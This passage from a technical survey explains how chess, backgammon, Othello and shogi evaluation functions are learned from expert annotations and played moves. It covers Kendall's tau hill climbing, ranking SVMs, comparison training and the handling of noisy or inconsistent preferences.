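$$\tau = \frac{S^+ - S^-}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

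Tau is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Pairs with equal grades or equal scores count in neither $S^+$ nor $S^-$ but still count in the denominator, so ties prevent tau from reaching 1 or −1. In the study's full collection of positions, about a sixth of all pairs have equal grades, so a program that ordered all the remaining pairs correctly would reach only about 0.83.

Gomboc and colleagues illustrate the calculation with fourteen positions. The table shows how many positions have each combination of human grade and program score:

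| Score | −+ | ∓ | ⩱ | = | ⩲ | ± | +− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1 | | | | | | |
| −0.4 | | | 1 | | | 1 | |
| −0.1 | | 1 | 1 | | | | 1 |
| 0.0 | | 1 | | 2 | | | |
| 0.6 | 1 | | | | 2 | | |
| 0.9 | | | | | | | 1 |
| 2.4 | | | | | | 1 | |

Fourteen positions make 91 pairs, of which 51 are concordant, 25 are discordant and 15 involve a tie. Tau is therefore (51 − 25)/91, or 0.286. (The Dallas lecture leaves ties out of the denominator, which would give 26/76, or 0.34.) Much of the disagreement comes from a few positions. The program gives −0.1 to a position that the annotator considers winning for White, and that position is in seven of the 25 discordant pairs.

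Checking every pair is easy for fourteen positions, but Gomboc and colleagues did most of their tuning on a random sample of 32,768, which makes about 537 million pairs, and they had to recompute tau for every set of weights they tried. The table makes it possible to count pairs in groups instead of one by one. For example, the position with grade ⩱ and score −0.4 forms a concordant pair with each position that is graded better for White and has a higher score. Those positions all lie below it and to its right, and the total in that rectangle is 7, so there are seven such pairs. Discordant partners lie below and to the left. Counting each pair from its upper position covers every pair once.

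Adding up a rectangle for each cell would still repeat most of the work, because the rectangles overlap. The program therefore first builds a second table of partial sums, in which each entry $R$ is the total of all cells at or beyond that point, downwards and to the right. It starts in the bottom right corner and obtains each new entry from ones that it already has. If $N_{xy}$ is the count in row $x$ and column $y$, then

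$$R_{x,y} = N_{x,y} + R_{x+1,y} + R_{x,y+1} - R_{x+1,y+1}.$$

The last term corrects for the overlap between the previous two. Once the table is complete, the number of concordant partners for any cell is a single entry, and the number of discordant partners is the difference between two entries.

The amount of computation now depends on the number of cells instead of the number of pairs. With seven grades and about 0.4 distinct scores per position in the study, 32,768 positions need roughly 92,000 cells. The program also has to sort the scores, but this is quick. Gomboc and colleagues found that the time spent computing tau was negligible compared with the searches that produce the scores.

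Finding better weights is harder, since tau is a count of pairs and has the drawback of all such counts. As a weight changes, tau stays level until some pair changes order, and then it jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the usual methods of following a slope uphill have nothing to follow. Gomboc and colleagues estimate the slope by experiment instead:

1. Compute tau for the current weights.
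2. Choose one weight and a small step, at first about 1 per cent of the weight.
3. Compute tau with that weight raised by the step, and again with it lowered by the step. Leave the other weights alone.
4. Choose a new value for the weight from the three results.
5. Do the same for each of the other weights, then adopt all the new values together and repeat.

The choice in step 4 depends on how the three results compare. If they are nearly equal, the weight stays the same. If tau rises steadily in one direction, the weight moves that way by at most three times the step. If both test values give a higher tau than the current value, the weight moves to the better of them. If the current value gives a higher tau than both, the program fits a parabola through the three points and moves the weight to its peak. Simpler versions of the procedure, such as testing only one new value per weight, did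 worse.

With eleven weights, each round requires 23 values of tau, and computing each value requires a search from every position in the sample. When each search examined 1,024 positions, one value took about two minutes to compute. The 23 calculations don't depend on each other, so with enough computers a whole round also took about two minutes. Crafty stored scores in whole hundredths of a pawn, so rounding could have hidden the effect of a small change to a weight. Gomboc and colleagues therefore switched to fractional scores for learning, which made the program two to three times slower, and went back to whole numbers for matches.

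When Gomboc and colleagues started all eleven weights at 50, the values of a bishop and a knight climbed to about 285, close to the 300 that Crafty's author had chosen by hand. Tau rose quickly during this climb and more slowly afterwards. So the method can recover sensible piece values from the order of the grades, although they describe the climb as arduous because it took so many rounds. Unlike the convex objectives, hill climbing can also stop at a local peak, where every small change lowers tau although a better set of weights exists elsewhere.

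Fitting the weights by measuring tau requires little of the program. The ranking SVM needs the feature values of each position and a utility function that is a weighted sum, whereas tau needs only the program's final scores, however they are calculated. In the Crafty study, six of the weights were scaling factors that each control many smaller terms. The program also searched ahead before scoring a position, so changing a weight could change which position it evaluated at the end of the search. Measuring the change in tau accounts for these effects without a mathematical description of them.

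Tau also measures what a user of the comparisons cares about, the number of pairs in the right order, and it rises only when that number does. Suppose that one set of weights misorders a single pair by 3, while another misorders three pairs by 0.1 each, and that both meet the margin everywhere else. Tau is higher for the set with one mistake, but the hinge loss is lower for the set with three (3.3 against 4). Gomboc and colleagues made a similar argument against Spearman's correlation, which is based on the differences between ranks, so a few extreme positions can have a large effect on it.

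Tau rose each time Crafty searched one move deeper, from 0.21 at one move ahead to 0.64 at ten (counting each side's moves separately). Deeper search is known to make programs play better, so this is good evidence that higher agreement with annotators goes with better evaluation, at least over that wide range. It is weaker evidence about the small gains that occur late in tuning.

### Linear and non-linear functions

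A weighted sum can't represent every preference. For example, a safe king may matter more while the queens are on the board, and a sum with fixed weights can capture this only if someone adds a feature for the combination. For the Cuckoo study, Wirth and Fürnkranz built a detailed evaluation function with 650 features, to compare with the 16 that the program exposes directly. They had to leave out Cuckoo's separate endgame evaluation and its castling bonus because neither could be expressed as a sum. A non-linear function, such as a neural network, could learn combinations of features by itself.

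A non-linear classifier cannot simply replace the linear one. The reduction to classification works because the score of a difference is the difference of two scores, which is true only of linear functions. The differences A − C, C − B and B − A add up to zero, so a linear classifier's scores for them also add up to zero and cannot all be positive. A non-linear classifier can give all three positive scores and so prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, a cycle that no utility function can produce. In Wirth and Fürnkranz's experiments, random forests and a neural network predicted comparisons a few percentage points better than the linear classifiers, but this does not mean that they learned a better evaluation function.

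The remedy is to make the learner score each position separately and then compare the scores. Wirth describes how Tesauro did this for backgammon in 1988. Tesauro trained a network with two identical halves, one for each position. After training, he could separate the halves and use either one to evaluate positions. Christiano and colleagues later used deep networks in a similar way, applying the logistic loss to the difference between the two outputs.

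Wirth and Fürnkranz kept to weighted sums mainly for speed. A chess program evaluates an enormous number of positions before each move, and the faster it evaluates them, the deeper it can search. They never tried the non-linear functions in Cuckoo because of the extra computation. Gaining a few points in accuracy could easily help less than the lost search depth would hurt, but nobody can know without a test.

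Flexible functions also need more data. Wirth and colleagues expect non-linear utilities to require more preferences because the learning problem is more complex, although the features don't have to be designed by hand. Even linear functions need more data when they have more weights. A table with a value for each of the six kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares has 384 entries, but Gomboc and colleagues point out that at most 32 of them can apply to any one position. In the Cuckoo study, a quarter of the games was enough to tune 16 weights, whereas the function with 650 weights was still improving when the data ran out, and several of its weights were zero.

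Weighted sums are also much easier for people to interpret than neural networks. Cuckoo's own function gives each of its sixteen features a weight of 1, so Wirth could rescale the learned weights to the same total and see which features were overvalued or undervalued. The weight for material was far too low, which led him to look for the cause in the annotations. Gomboc and colleagues noticed that the bonus for a rook behind a passed pawn fell well below Crafty's default of 40, although human players consider the feature important. They suspected that the feature was too general, since such a rook is often slightly useful and occasionally decisive, and suggested a smaller bonus together with a second, more specific feature.

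### Weights that the data leave unsettled

A weight can be easy to interpret but unreliable, especially when its feature seldom differs between the two positions in a pair. In the Cuckoo study's move comparisons, castling differed in only about 15 per cent of pairs, and one of the bishop features differed in only 0.3 per cent.

Wirth and Fürnkranz trained the function on ten random samples of each size to see how much the weights depended on the choice of data. Most weights settled towards a stable average as the samples grew. Five did not, including those for castling and the rare bishop feature, and these five varied the most in samples of 5 per cent. The weight for the bishop feature varied so much because a sample of that size contains only about thirty comparisons in which the feature differs.

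Rarity is a less convincing explanation for castling, because a 5 per cent sample should still contain about 1,500 comparisons in which that feature differs, which is a fair number for a single weight. The other three unstable weights belong to the tables that score bishops, queens and rooks by the squares they stand on. Wirth and Fürnkranz give no figures for how often these scores differ, but they may change together with other features. For example, when a player loses his queen, both the material difference and the score for the queen's square change. When two features change together, a learner can estimate their combined effect well and still divide it between them almost arbitrarily.

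An unstable weight does not always make the program play worse. Gomboc and colleagues found that Crafty seemed to play about equally well over a wide range of values for the weight on blocked pawns. If a feature rarely affects a decision, its weight will be hard to estimate from either the comparisons or the games.

Resampling shows how uncertain each weight is, but a single run of the ranking SVM returns only the weights themselves. Many of the later methods that Wirth and colleagues survey keep a probability distribution over all possible weights. They begin with a prior distribution and multiply it by the probability of each observed comparison given the weights, often under a logistic or similar model. If the comparisons give little information about a weight, it keeps a wide range of plausible values. The distribution usually has no simple formula, so these methods have to approximate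 it by drawing many samples, which takes a lot of computation.

### When order is not enough

More data can determine a weight that affects few of the existing comparisons. But some properties of a utility function stay undetermined even if the annotator compares every pair of positions without error. In the two-feature example, the weights (3, 1) give A, C and B utilities of 3, 1 and 0, while the weights (3, 2) give them utilities of 3, 2 and 0. Both sets of weights rank A first, C second and B last, and both meet the margin of 1, so pairwise comparisons of the three positions cannot distinguish between the two sets.

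Now suppose that White can choose between reaching C for certain and an even gamble between B and A. The gamble has an expected utility of 1.5 in either case:

| Utilities of B, C, A | Even gamble between B and A | C for certain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1 | the gamble |
| 0, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2 | C |

The two functions rank the certain outcomes in the same order but rank the gamble differently. The ranking SVM's solution, (2, 1), makes the gamble exactly as good as C. This tie follows from requiring the same margin for both comparisons and then choosing the smallest weights, not from anything about chess.

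Minimax uses only the order of positions, so the ambiguity does little harm in chess. It does matter for a backgammon program that averages over dice rolls, usually with a variant of minimax called expectimax. But once a backgammon player has rolled, each move leads to a known position, so a function that orders those positions correctly is enough to pick the best. The player needs more than the order only if he wants to compute the positions' values by looking further ahead.

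The survey by Wirth and colleagues gives a general rule for using a value-based utility, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility in the next state. When the result of an action is certain, the choice depends only on the order of the states, but when it is uncertain, the choice also depends on the size of the gaps between their utilities. Comparisons between outcomes that are certain cannot establish the size of those gaps.

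The logistic model derives the size of each gap in utility from how often people disagree, so it can overstate differences that are obvious but unimportant. Nearly every strong player would rather have an extra pawn than not, other things being equal, and the model would turn this near-unanimity into a large gap even if the pawn hardly affected the result. Position annotations contain no judgements about risk, so to learn what an expert would risk, one has to ask her. For example, one could offer her a choice between a certain C and a gamble between A and B, and find the chance of A at which she is indifferent. If B, C and A have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, that chance is one in three, and if they have utilities of 0, 2 and 3, it is two in three.

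## Using the moves players chose when annotations are scarce

Fewer than 2 per cent of the games in the ChessBase collection had annotations, but every game records the moves the players made. A chess player typically chooses from about thirty legal moves. If he chooses a move because he likes the position it leads to, even an unannotated game supplies comparisons between that position and the ones the other moves would have led to.

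### What a played move implies

Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010), in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, state the assumption in two steps. A player who makes the move $m_i$ prefers it to every alternative $m_j$, and he does so because he prefers the resulting position $P_i$ to the position $P_j$ that the alternative would have produced:

$$m_i \succ m_j \iff P_i \succ P_j.$$

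A position with $n$ legal moves therefore gives $n-1$ comparisons, each between the position after the played move and the position after one of the other moves. The choice doesn't rank the rejected moves against each other. The learner can then fit weights to these comparisons as usual, for example with a ranking SVM.

The annotated game discussed earlier shows how the assumption can fail. Black played 12...Qg6, which the annotator marked "?", judging that Black had a better move. A learner trained only on the moves played would rank 12...Qg6 above every other legal move in that position.

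Equally good alternatives cause a milder problem. A player who can recapture equally well with either of two rooks still has to choose one, and the learner is then trained to rank the resulting position above the other. When many players face the same choice and split evenly, their comparisons roughly cancel out. But most middlegame positions occur only once, so there is no opposite comparison to cancel the first.

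A weak player's moves add errors of both judgement and attention to the data. He may never have noticed the best move, in which case playing another doesn't show that he judged the best move to be worse. Scattered oversights tend to average out over thousands of games, but the learned weights will reflect misjudgements that many players share.

### Comparison training in backgammon

Tesauro proposed learning from recorded choices in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989). He and Sejnowski had already trained a backgammon network on expert evaluations, as described in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1987). That network scored a move given the positions before and after it. To train such a network properly, an expert has to score bad moves as well as good ones, or the network will give every move a high score. Scoring every hopeless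 move is tedious, and it is much easier to record which moves an expert plays.

Tesauro's new network took two positions as input, $a$ and $b$, that the player could reach with the same dice roll. Its target output was 1 if $a$ was better and 0 if $b$ was. An ordinary network trained in this way could change which position it preferred when the two inputs were swapped. It could also prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to a third position $c$, and $c$ to $a$, as non-linear classifiers can.

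He ruled out both by building the network from two halves that share their weights. Each half maps one position to a single number, $V(a)$ or $V(b)$. The two numbers enter the output unit with opposite signs, so the output depends on the difference $V(a)-V(b)$, as in the logistic model. Swapping the positions therefore turns an output of 0.8 into 0.2, and cycles are impossible because each position has a single score.

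Tesauro trained the network on games in which he had played both sides himself. He divided the positions into five types, trained a separate network for each, and held back 200 positions of each type for testing. The table shows how often the old and new networks chose the same move as he had:

| Type of position | Scoring moves | Comparing positions |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing off (removing one's own pieces) | 82% | 83% |
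| Bearing in (bringing them home) | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All others | 58% | 65% |

The last row matters most, because it covers the largest and hardest group of positions. Tesauro called the gain there huge, although it amounts to 14 more correct choices out of 200. The new network also won more games than the old one. The share of wins rose from 59 to 64 per cent against Gammontool, a commercial program, and from about 35 to 42 per cent against Tesauro himself. The old network had made an atrocious blunder in about every other game. The new one blundered less often and less badly, and its mistakes were understandable.

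Comparison may not explain all of the improvement. The old network had 651 inputs, including hand-made descriptions of what each move did, whereas the new one had 289 inputs that described only the final position. Tesauro also thought that the old network's training scores had been noisy. The new network nevertheless did better with about 300 weights than the old one had with 8,000. It had no hidden units, because adding them did not help, so $V$ was a weighted sum of the inputs.

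He hoped that $V$ would also help a program decide when to double the stakes, since it scores a position on its own. This was optimistic, because the doubling decision depends on the chance of winning, and choices between moves mainly show which position is better.

Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* reports that Neurogammon, a program he trained on recorded expert games, won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then turned to temporal-difference learning, in which a program plays itself and adjusts its estimate for each position towards its estimates for later ones. Paulsen and Fürnkranz describe this method as considerably more successful. Backgammon programs can generate as many games as they need, so experts' choices soon became less valuable for training them.

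### King safety in Deep Blue

Tesauro later applied comparison training to chess. According to Gomboc and colleagues, he used a database of expert positions to show that the 1996 version of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue gave too little weight to king safety. The Deep Blue team raised the king-safety weights before the 1997 rematch with world champion Garry Kasparov, and the machine won.

It is hard to establish that the method made a crucial difference to the match, as Paulsen and Fürnkranz say it did. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attribute the victory to several factors, including a purpose-built search chip, massive parallelism and a complex evaluation function. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, also point out that Tesauro did not explain how Deep Blue's weights were adjusted, or say whether the process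 was automatic. The safer conclusion is that comparison training was useful for diagnosis, because it identified a group of weights that the programmers had set too low and could correct by hand.

### Othello and the choice of pairs

*Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello* (Runarsson and Lucas, 2014) contains the most careful comparison of ways to learn from played moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it. The player with more discs at the end wins. Corners are valuable because nobody can turn a disc placed there. Placing a disc next to an empty corner often helps the opponent take that corner.

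Runarsson and Lucas used two sets of features, each combined in a weighted sum. The simpler set gives each square three weights, for empty, black and white, which makes 192 weights. The richer set uses n-tuples, which are fixed groups of four to six squares. A group of four squares can hold $3^4 = 81$ patterns of discs, and each pattern has its own weight. The program counts how often each pattern occurs across all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Fifteen groups give 6,561 weights. The function is still a sum, but it can capture how neighbouring discs work together.

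The training data came from 1,000 games in the French Othello league, and another 1,000 games served as a test. For each move, the program generated the position after every legal alternative. This gave more than 400,000 training examples. Four kinds of learner then worked with the same games and features:

| Method | What the weights should achieve |
|---|---|
| Preference learning | The position after the played move scores higher than each alternative, by a margin |
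| Bradley–Terry | The played move is the probable winner of a contest among all the legal moves |
| Direct classification | Positions after played moves get positive scores, and the alternatives get negative ones |
| Least-squares temporal differences | The score of a position predicts who will win the game |

The Bradley–Terry method extends the logistic model from pairs to any number of options. Each feature has a strength, and the strength of a move is the product of the strengths of its features. The probability that the player chooses a move is its strength divided by the total strength of all legal moves. Rémi Coulom had introduced this method for Go, where it was among the best at predicting moves.

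The temporal-difference method uses the results of the games and the assumption that successive positions should have similar values, but not the alternatives to the moves played. It solves for the weights directly instead of adjusting them in small steps.

With the n-tuples, the best version of preference learning predicted 53 per cent of the human players' moves. Bradley–Terry and direct classification were well behind, and temporal differences did worst. Moves in the middle of the game were hardest to predict, because players have more moves to choose from and positions vary more. Even the best function predicted only about 40 per cent of them. With the simpler features, Bradley–Terry came first by a small but statistically significant margin.

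The learned weights help explain the weak result for temporal differences. With the simple features, only preference learning reliably found both that corners are good and that the squares beside them are dangerous. The temporal-difference method learned the value of corners but not the danger of the squares beside them. By late in the game, whoever has taken a corner has often turned the discs next to it as well, so having played there no longer looks like a mistake. Preference learning compares each move with its alternatives, so it can identify the mistake when the player makes it.

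Runarsson and Lucas then held a tournament between 17 functions, including several from earlier research. Each program looked one move ahead and played 32,000 games from a fixed set of 1,000 openings. The preference learner with n-tuples was one of the two best. The other came from a combination of temporal-difference learning and coevolution, in which a population of players improves by competing. When only the seven strongest n-tuple players met, the preference learner beat every opponent, including its closest rival, by 1,134.5 points to 865.5. That rival did better against weak players. Runarsson and Lucas suggest this was because its training had included a lot of poor play, whereas the preference learner was trained only on games between strong players.

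### Why the pairs made such a difference

Direct classification and preference learning used the same moves, the same features and the same software, so the difference between them comes from how they present the choice. Suppose that a player who is winning can move to positions worth 5 or 4, and that a player who is losing can move to positions worth −3 or −4. Both choose correctly:

| | Played | Rejected | Difference |
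|---|---|---|---|
| Winning player | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Losing player | −3 | −4 | 1 |

Suppose a winning player chooses a position worth 5 over one worth 4, and a losing player chooses one worth −3 over one worth −4. A classifier has to put 5 and −3 in one class and 4 and −4 in the other. No threshold can do this, because the winning player rejected a better position than the losing player accepted, so the classifier would have to distort the values to fit the labels. Learning from the differences between played and rejected positions avoids this conflict, because both differences are positive. Played moves, like move symbols, indicate how good a move is only relative to its alternatives.

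Subtracting one position from another also removes whatever they have in common. With the simple features, every position has 64 active features, but two positions that arise from the same choice differ on average in only about 12, so training can focus on what the player's decision changed. Direct classification also has to deal with imbalanced data, because each decision provides one played move and many rejected ones. Runarsson and Lucas corrected for this imbalance, which helped slightly, but the comparisons still gave better predictions.

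The results also depended on how the learner treated the two colours. In one version of preference learning, Black chose the position with the highest score and White the one with the lowest. In the other, the program swapped the colours of all the discs whenever White was to move, so that every decision looked like Black's. The version with the swap predicted moves better and played better when it used the n-tuples. Runarsson and Lucas explain that the swap effectively doubles the training data. When White takes a corner, the learner adjusts the same weights as when Black does, instead of learning about white corners separately.

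The two versions would be identical if swapping the colours always reversed the sign of the score. If $\tilde p$ is position $p$ with the colours exchanged, this condition is

$$U(\tilde p) = -U(p).$$

Under this condition, the move with the lowest score on the original board has the highest score on the swapped board, so both versions give the same move and the same comparisons to learn from. The n-tuple function doesn't have this symmetry, because black and white patterns have separate weights. Hoki and Kaneko built the symmetry into their shogi functions from the start.

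Preference learning's large lead over Bradley–Terry comes more from its use of pattern counts than from the choice of pairs. Coulom's Bradley–Terry model requires features that are either present or absent, but an n-tuple pattern can occur up to eight times on one board, so Runarsson and Lucas had to discard the counts to apply it. When they did the same for preference learning, its accuracy fell from 49.4 to 44.5 per cent, still two points higher than Bradley–Terry. The lost counts therefore account for about five of the seven points between the two methods.

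They also tested whether ambiguous choices were harmful. Using simulated games, they removed every training position in which the played move was not clearly better than the next best one. This didn't improve the predictions. With a few hundred thousand examples and strong players, the learner seems able to average out ties.

### Chess functions trained on weak players

Paulsen and Fürnkranz hoped to produce weaker chess opponents by learning how players of a given strength evaluate positions, so that the program would play at the same strength. Commercial chess programs usually search less deeply or add random mistakes to make the game easier for beginners.

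The study used games by players with Elo ratings of about 1000, 1200, 1400 and 1600, a range from beginners to average club players. It took one position from every five moves of a game and compared the move played with every other legal move, which gave between 0.6 million and 2.4 million comparisons per rating group. For each group, a ranking SVM then fitted 332 weights for TSCP, a simple chess program. The weights covered the values of the pieces, the squares they stood on, and a few properties of pawns and rooks.

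Many of the weights made sense. Doubled pawns counted as bad and passed pawns as good, and the three bonuses for well-placed rooks rose with the strength of the players. But a queen was worth only slightly more than five pawns instead of the usual nine, and a rook about 3.3 instead of five. Paulsen and Fürnkranz guess that weak players often blunder even after winning a queen, so an extra queen counts for less.

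This explanation has a gap, because the learner was never given the results of the games. Missed captures may explain the low value better. Each time a player overlooks a free queen, his move counts as a preference for not taking it, and under the hinge loss the penalty for that comparison grows with the queen's value. When he does take the queen, a value well below nine pawns is enough to satisfy the margin. The oversights therefore lower the queen's value, and the correct captures do little to raise it.

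The real test was whether the four functions played at different strengths. They met each other and TSCP's original, hand-set function in matches of 100 games, with these results for search depths of two and four moves (counting each side's moves separately):

| Function trained on players rated | Score against the 1000 function, depth 2 | Depth 4 | Score against the original, depth 2 | Depth 4 |
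|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | – | – | 36.5 | 22 |
| 1200 | 59 | 68.5 | 37 | 35.5 |
| 1400 | 56 | 58 | 36.5 | 38 |
| 1600 | 63.5 | 53 | 43.5 | 26.5 |

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1600 should score about 97 points in 100 games against one rated 1000. The 1600 function scored 63.5 against the 1000 function at one depth and 53 at the other. On an internet chess server, its average rating was only 38 points higher than the 1000 function's. Each program's rating in fast games rose by more than 700 points when it searched as deeply as the clock allowed instead of one move ahead.

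These weights therefore capture little of the difference between a beginner and a club player. Weak players lose largely because they overlook things that a searching program will find, whatever its weights. Paulsen and Fürnkranz conclude that it is hard to weaken a program much through a sensible evaluation function, even on purpose. This is reassuring for anyone who has to learn from mediocre games. But all four functions lost to the original, so none was a good substitute for weights set by hand.

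### Comparing positions after a search in shogi

A played move, like an annotated one, can leave the board in the middle of an exchange. Paulsen and Fürnkranz therefore compared the positions at the end of the program's expected lines of play, as the team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had done in the 1980s. Kaneko and Yamaguchi, in *Learning of Evaluation Functions by Game Records in Shogi*, applied this method to Japanese chess with more than 20,000 features. Hoki and Kaneko extended it to over forty million weights.

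Shogi players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. This gives them more legal moves than in chess and makes a material advantage less decisive, so a shogi program depends more on its evaluation function. Hoki and Kaneko's largest function has a weight for nearly every arrangement of a king and two other pieces, which is too many to set by hand.

For each training position, let $d$ be the move the expert played and $m$ any other legal move. Let $s_d$ and $s_m$ be the scores that the program gives these moves after a search, from the point of view of the player to move. The learner minimises

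$$\sum_{\text{positions}}\ \sum_{m \ne d} T(s_d - s_m), \qquad T(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{ax}},$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. If the two moves have equal scores, the penalty is 0.5. A lead of 100 points for the expert's move, a little less than a pawn, reduces it to about 0.06. If the expert's move is far behind, the penalty approaches 1. The total is thus close to the number of alternatives that the program ranks above the expert's moves.

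Unlike the hinge and logistic losses, this penalty has an upper limit, which suits data where some of the played moves are mistakes. However, it also makes the problem non-convex. When Hoki and Kaneko fitted only the thirteen piece values from 444 random starting points, the learner ended in different local minima.

As in the Crafty study, changing a weight may also change which position the search reaches. Hoki and Kaneko handle this by alternating between searching and learning:

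1. Search after every legal move in every training position, and store the position at the end of each expected line.
2. Treat these stored positions as fixed, and calculate for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the total penalty.
3. Change the weights by one unit in the better direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 31 times, then search again.

Equal steps are necessary because the slopes for common and rare features can differ by a factor of more than ten million. If the steps were proportional to the slope, the weights of rare features would hardly change. Hoki and Kaneko also keep the sum of the piece values constant, which fixes the scale, and they penalise the size of the other weights. Without that penalty, the largest function kept improving on the training games but began to do worse on new games after about fifty rounds. With the penalty, 96 per cent of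 the weights were zero.

The training set contained 47,566 games, most of them between professionals, and gave 368 million comparisons. A function with about 61,000 weights won 11 per cent of its games against an established shogi program before training and 59 per cent after. The same function won at most 19.5 per cent when trained with Hoki and Kaneko's version of Tesauro's comparison training. The function with over forty million weights was stronger still, and their program Bonanza used it to win the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2013. By then, no program with a handmade evaluation function had finished in the top five for five years.

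Hoki and Kaneko also trained the large function on the same number of amateur games, in five rating groups. Against the function trained on professional games, these functions scored from 33 per cent for the weakest group to 43 per cent for the second strongest. Stronger players' games therefore generally produced stronger functions, although the gaps between the functions were again far smaller than the gaps between the players. The experiment probably understates the effect of skill, because all the functions started from weights already learned from professional games. On the other hand, the amateurs had only 30 seconds per move, so haste may partly explain why the functions trained on their games did worse.

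In a small trial, Hoki and Kaneko added 39,312 weights to the evaluation function of the chess program Crafty. The program then chose the same moves as strong players slightly more often and solved a few more chess problems. These moderate gains are unsurprising because Crafty's author had already tuned it for years.

### Agreement with experts and strength of play

Two early results had suggested that this approach would disappoint. In 1985, Marsland, who later worked on the Crafty study, investigated how to tune a program towards recommended moves. Gomboc and colleagues report that tuning the program to rank these moves relatively high helped, but that trying to rank them above all alternatives was counterproductive. The Deep Thought team fitted their program's weights to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games and found that agreeing with grandmasters more often was "not really the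 same thing" as playing more strongly.

Marsland's warning is consistent with the fact that some positions have several equally good moves. If three moves are about equally good, training a learner to rank one of them first pushes its weights to express a preference that has no basis in the position. The later methods also aim to rank the played move first, but they add up penalties over pairs of moves. A played move ranked second out of thirty violates only one comparison, whereas one ranked last violates all 29. Most of the benefit therefore comes from moving the played move into the upper part of the ranking, which Marsland found useful. His own evidence is limited, however. Hoki and Kaneko note that his publication contains no experiments with practical chess programs.

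The Deep Thought warning has held up better. The rate of agreement with human moves counts every mismatch equally, whether the program chose an equally good move or lost its queen. Runarsson and Lucas point out that a program could match experts most of the time and still lose most of its games through a few disastrous errors. In their study, direct classification predicted moves about as well as Bradley–Terry but produced a weaker player. One strong Othello function from earlier research rarely chose the human experts' moves.

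Agreement is still useful for comparing versions of the same function. In shogi, agreement with the test games and playing strength rose together during training and levelled off at about the same time. Among 78 sets of piece values that Hoki and Kaneko tuned using a slightly deeper search, those with a lower total penalty tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.86. The correlation was −0.60 with the shallower search. The Deep Thought team also got better weights by searching more deeply during tuning. But even the largest shogi function agreed with only 37 per cent of the experts' moves after a shallow search, so a program can play very well while often choosing different moves from experts.

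### When to prefer played moves

The strongest argument for using played moves is that they give many more comparisons than annotations do. A chess game of forty moves by each side, with 29 alternatives to each move, gives about 2,300 comparisons, while the annotated games in the Cuckoo study gave about 60 each on average. A function with millions of weights needs data on that scale, and in many games nobody has published a large collection of annotations. But the annotated games were more than enough to fit sixteen weights. For a function of that size, the extra comparisons from played moves would bring more errors and little new information.

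Annotations also provide information that move choices cannot. The options in a choice all start from the same position, so they share most of its features. If White has had a better pawn structure for twenty moves, nearly every option will include it, and we can learn little about its value from his choices. Comparing position symbols from before and after he obtained it can provide evidence of that value. Searching a few moves ahead reduces this advantage of annotations but does not remove it.

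Training on played moves relies on the players' skill, so it makes sense to select games by rating and to avoid fast games. With annotations, the commentator's skill matters instead, so a grandmaster's notes on a game between two club players can be good training data even if the moves are not.

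## Dealing with noisy and inconsistent annotations

Annotators make mistakes, and they do not all use the symbols in the same way. The learner receives only comparisons, some of which it cannot satisfy, and the right remedy depends on why it cannot satisfy them.

### Five faults and their traces

The simplest fault is a mistake by the annotator, who may overlook a defence and mark a drawn position +−, or type −+ instead of +−. That grade is then inconsistent with nearly all the grades around it, and the learner can fit the game's other grades but not that one.

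Annotators can also use the same symbol for different advantages. Suppose that a generous annotator writes +− for advantages of at least 1.2 pawns, and a strict one only for at least 1.8. The first marks a position worth 1.3 pawns +−, and the second marks one worth 1.6 pawns ±. Each is right by his own standard, but a program that pairs these two positions records that White prefers the one worth 1.3 pawns. The difference in standards is visible in positions that both have graded, where their grades differ, nearly always in the same direction.

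A single annotator may be inconsistent too. He might grade the opening by one standard and the endgame by another, or mark an early position down because he knows who went on to lose. This is hard to detect, since he normally grades each position only once. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), a study from outside chess, suggests that such shifts are common. In it, 76 people chose between pairs of ways to divide a budget. The options came in three groups, which differed in the size of one transformation. Within every group, 69 people made choices that fitted a single ranking, but only 26 kept the same ranking across the groups. Some of these changes may reflect real preferences rather than lapses, because the options changed as well.

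Cycles were rarer in that study but did occur. In one, the 25–50–25 split beat 42–32–26, which beat 25–32–43, which beat 25–50–25. No utility function can fit all three choices. Position symbols can't produce a cycle within a game, because each position has one grade and the grades are in order, so if an annotator's judgements are cyclic, that won't show up in his grades.

Pooling several people's judgements can create a cycle even when each person is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters:

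| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Two of the three raters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A learner that fits the logistic model to these nine comparisons gives all three options the same utility, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although the raters split two to one.

Data can also conflict with a single scale without containing a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) divides the average preferences between items into a part that a scale can explain and a circular part. Suppose A leads B by 2, B leads C by 2, and A leads C by only 1. On a single scale, A's lead over C would be 4, the sum of the other two leads. The best scale has leads of 1, 1 and 2, and the rest is a circular part of 1 that favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. The order is still A,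 B, C. If the circular part were 3, C would lead A by 1 and there would be a cycle. This kind of analysis requires repeated judgements of the same items, which chess annotations provide mainly for popular openings.

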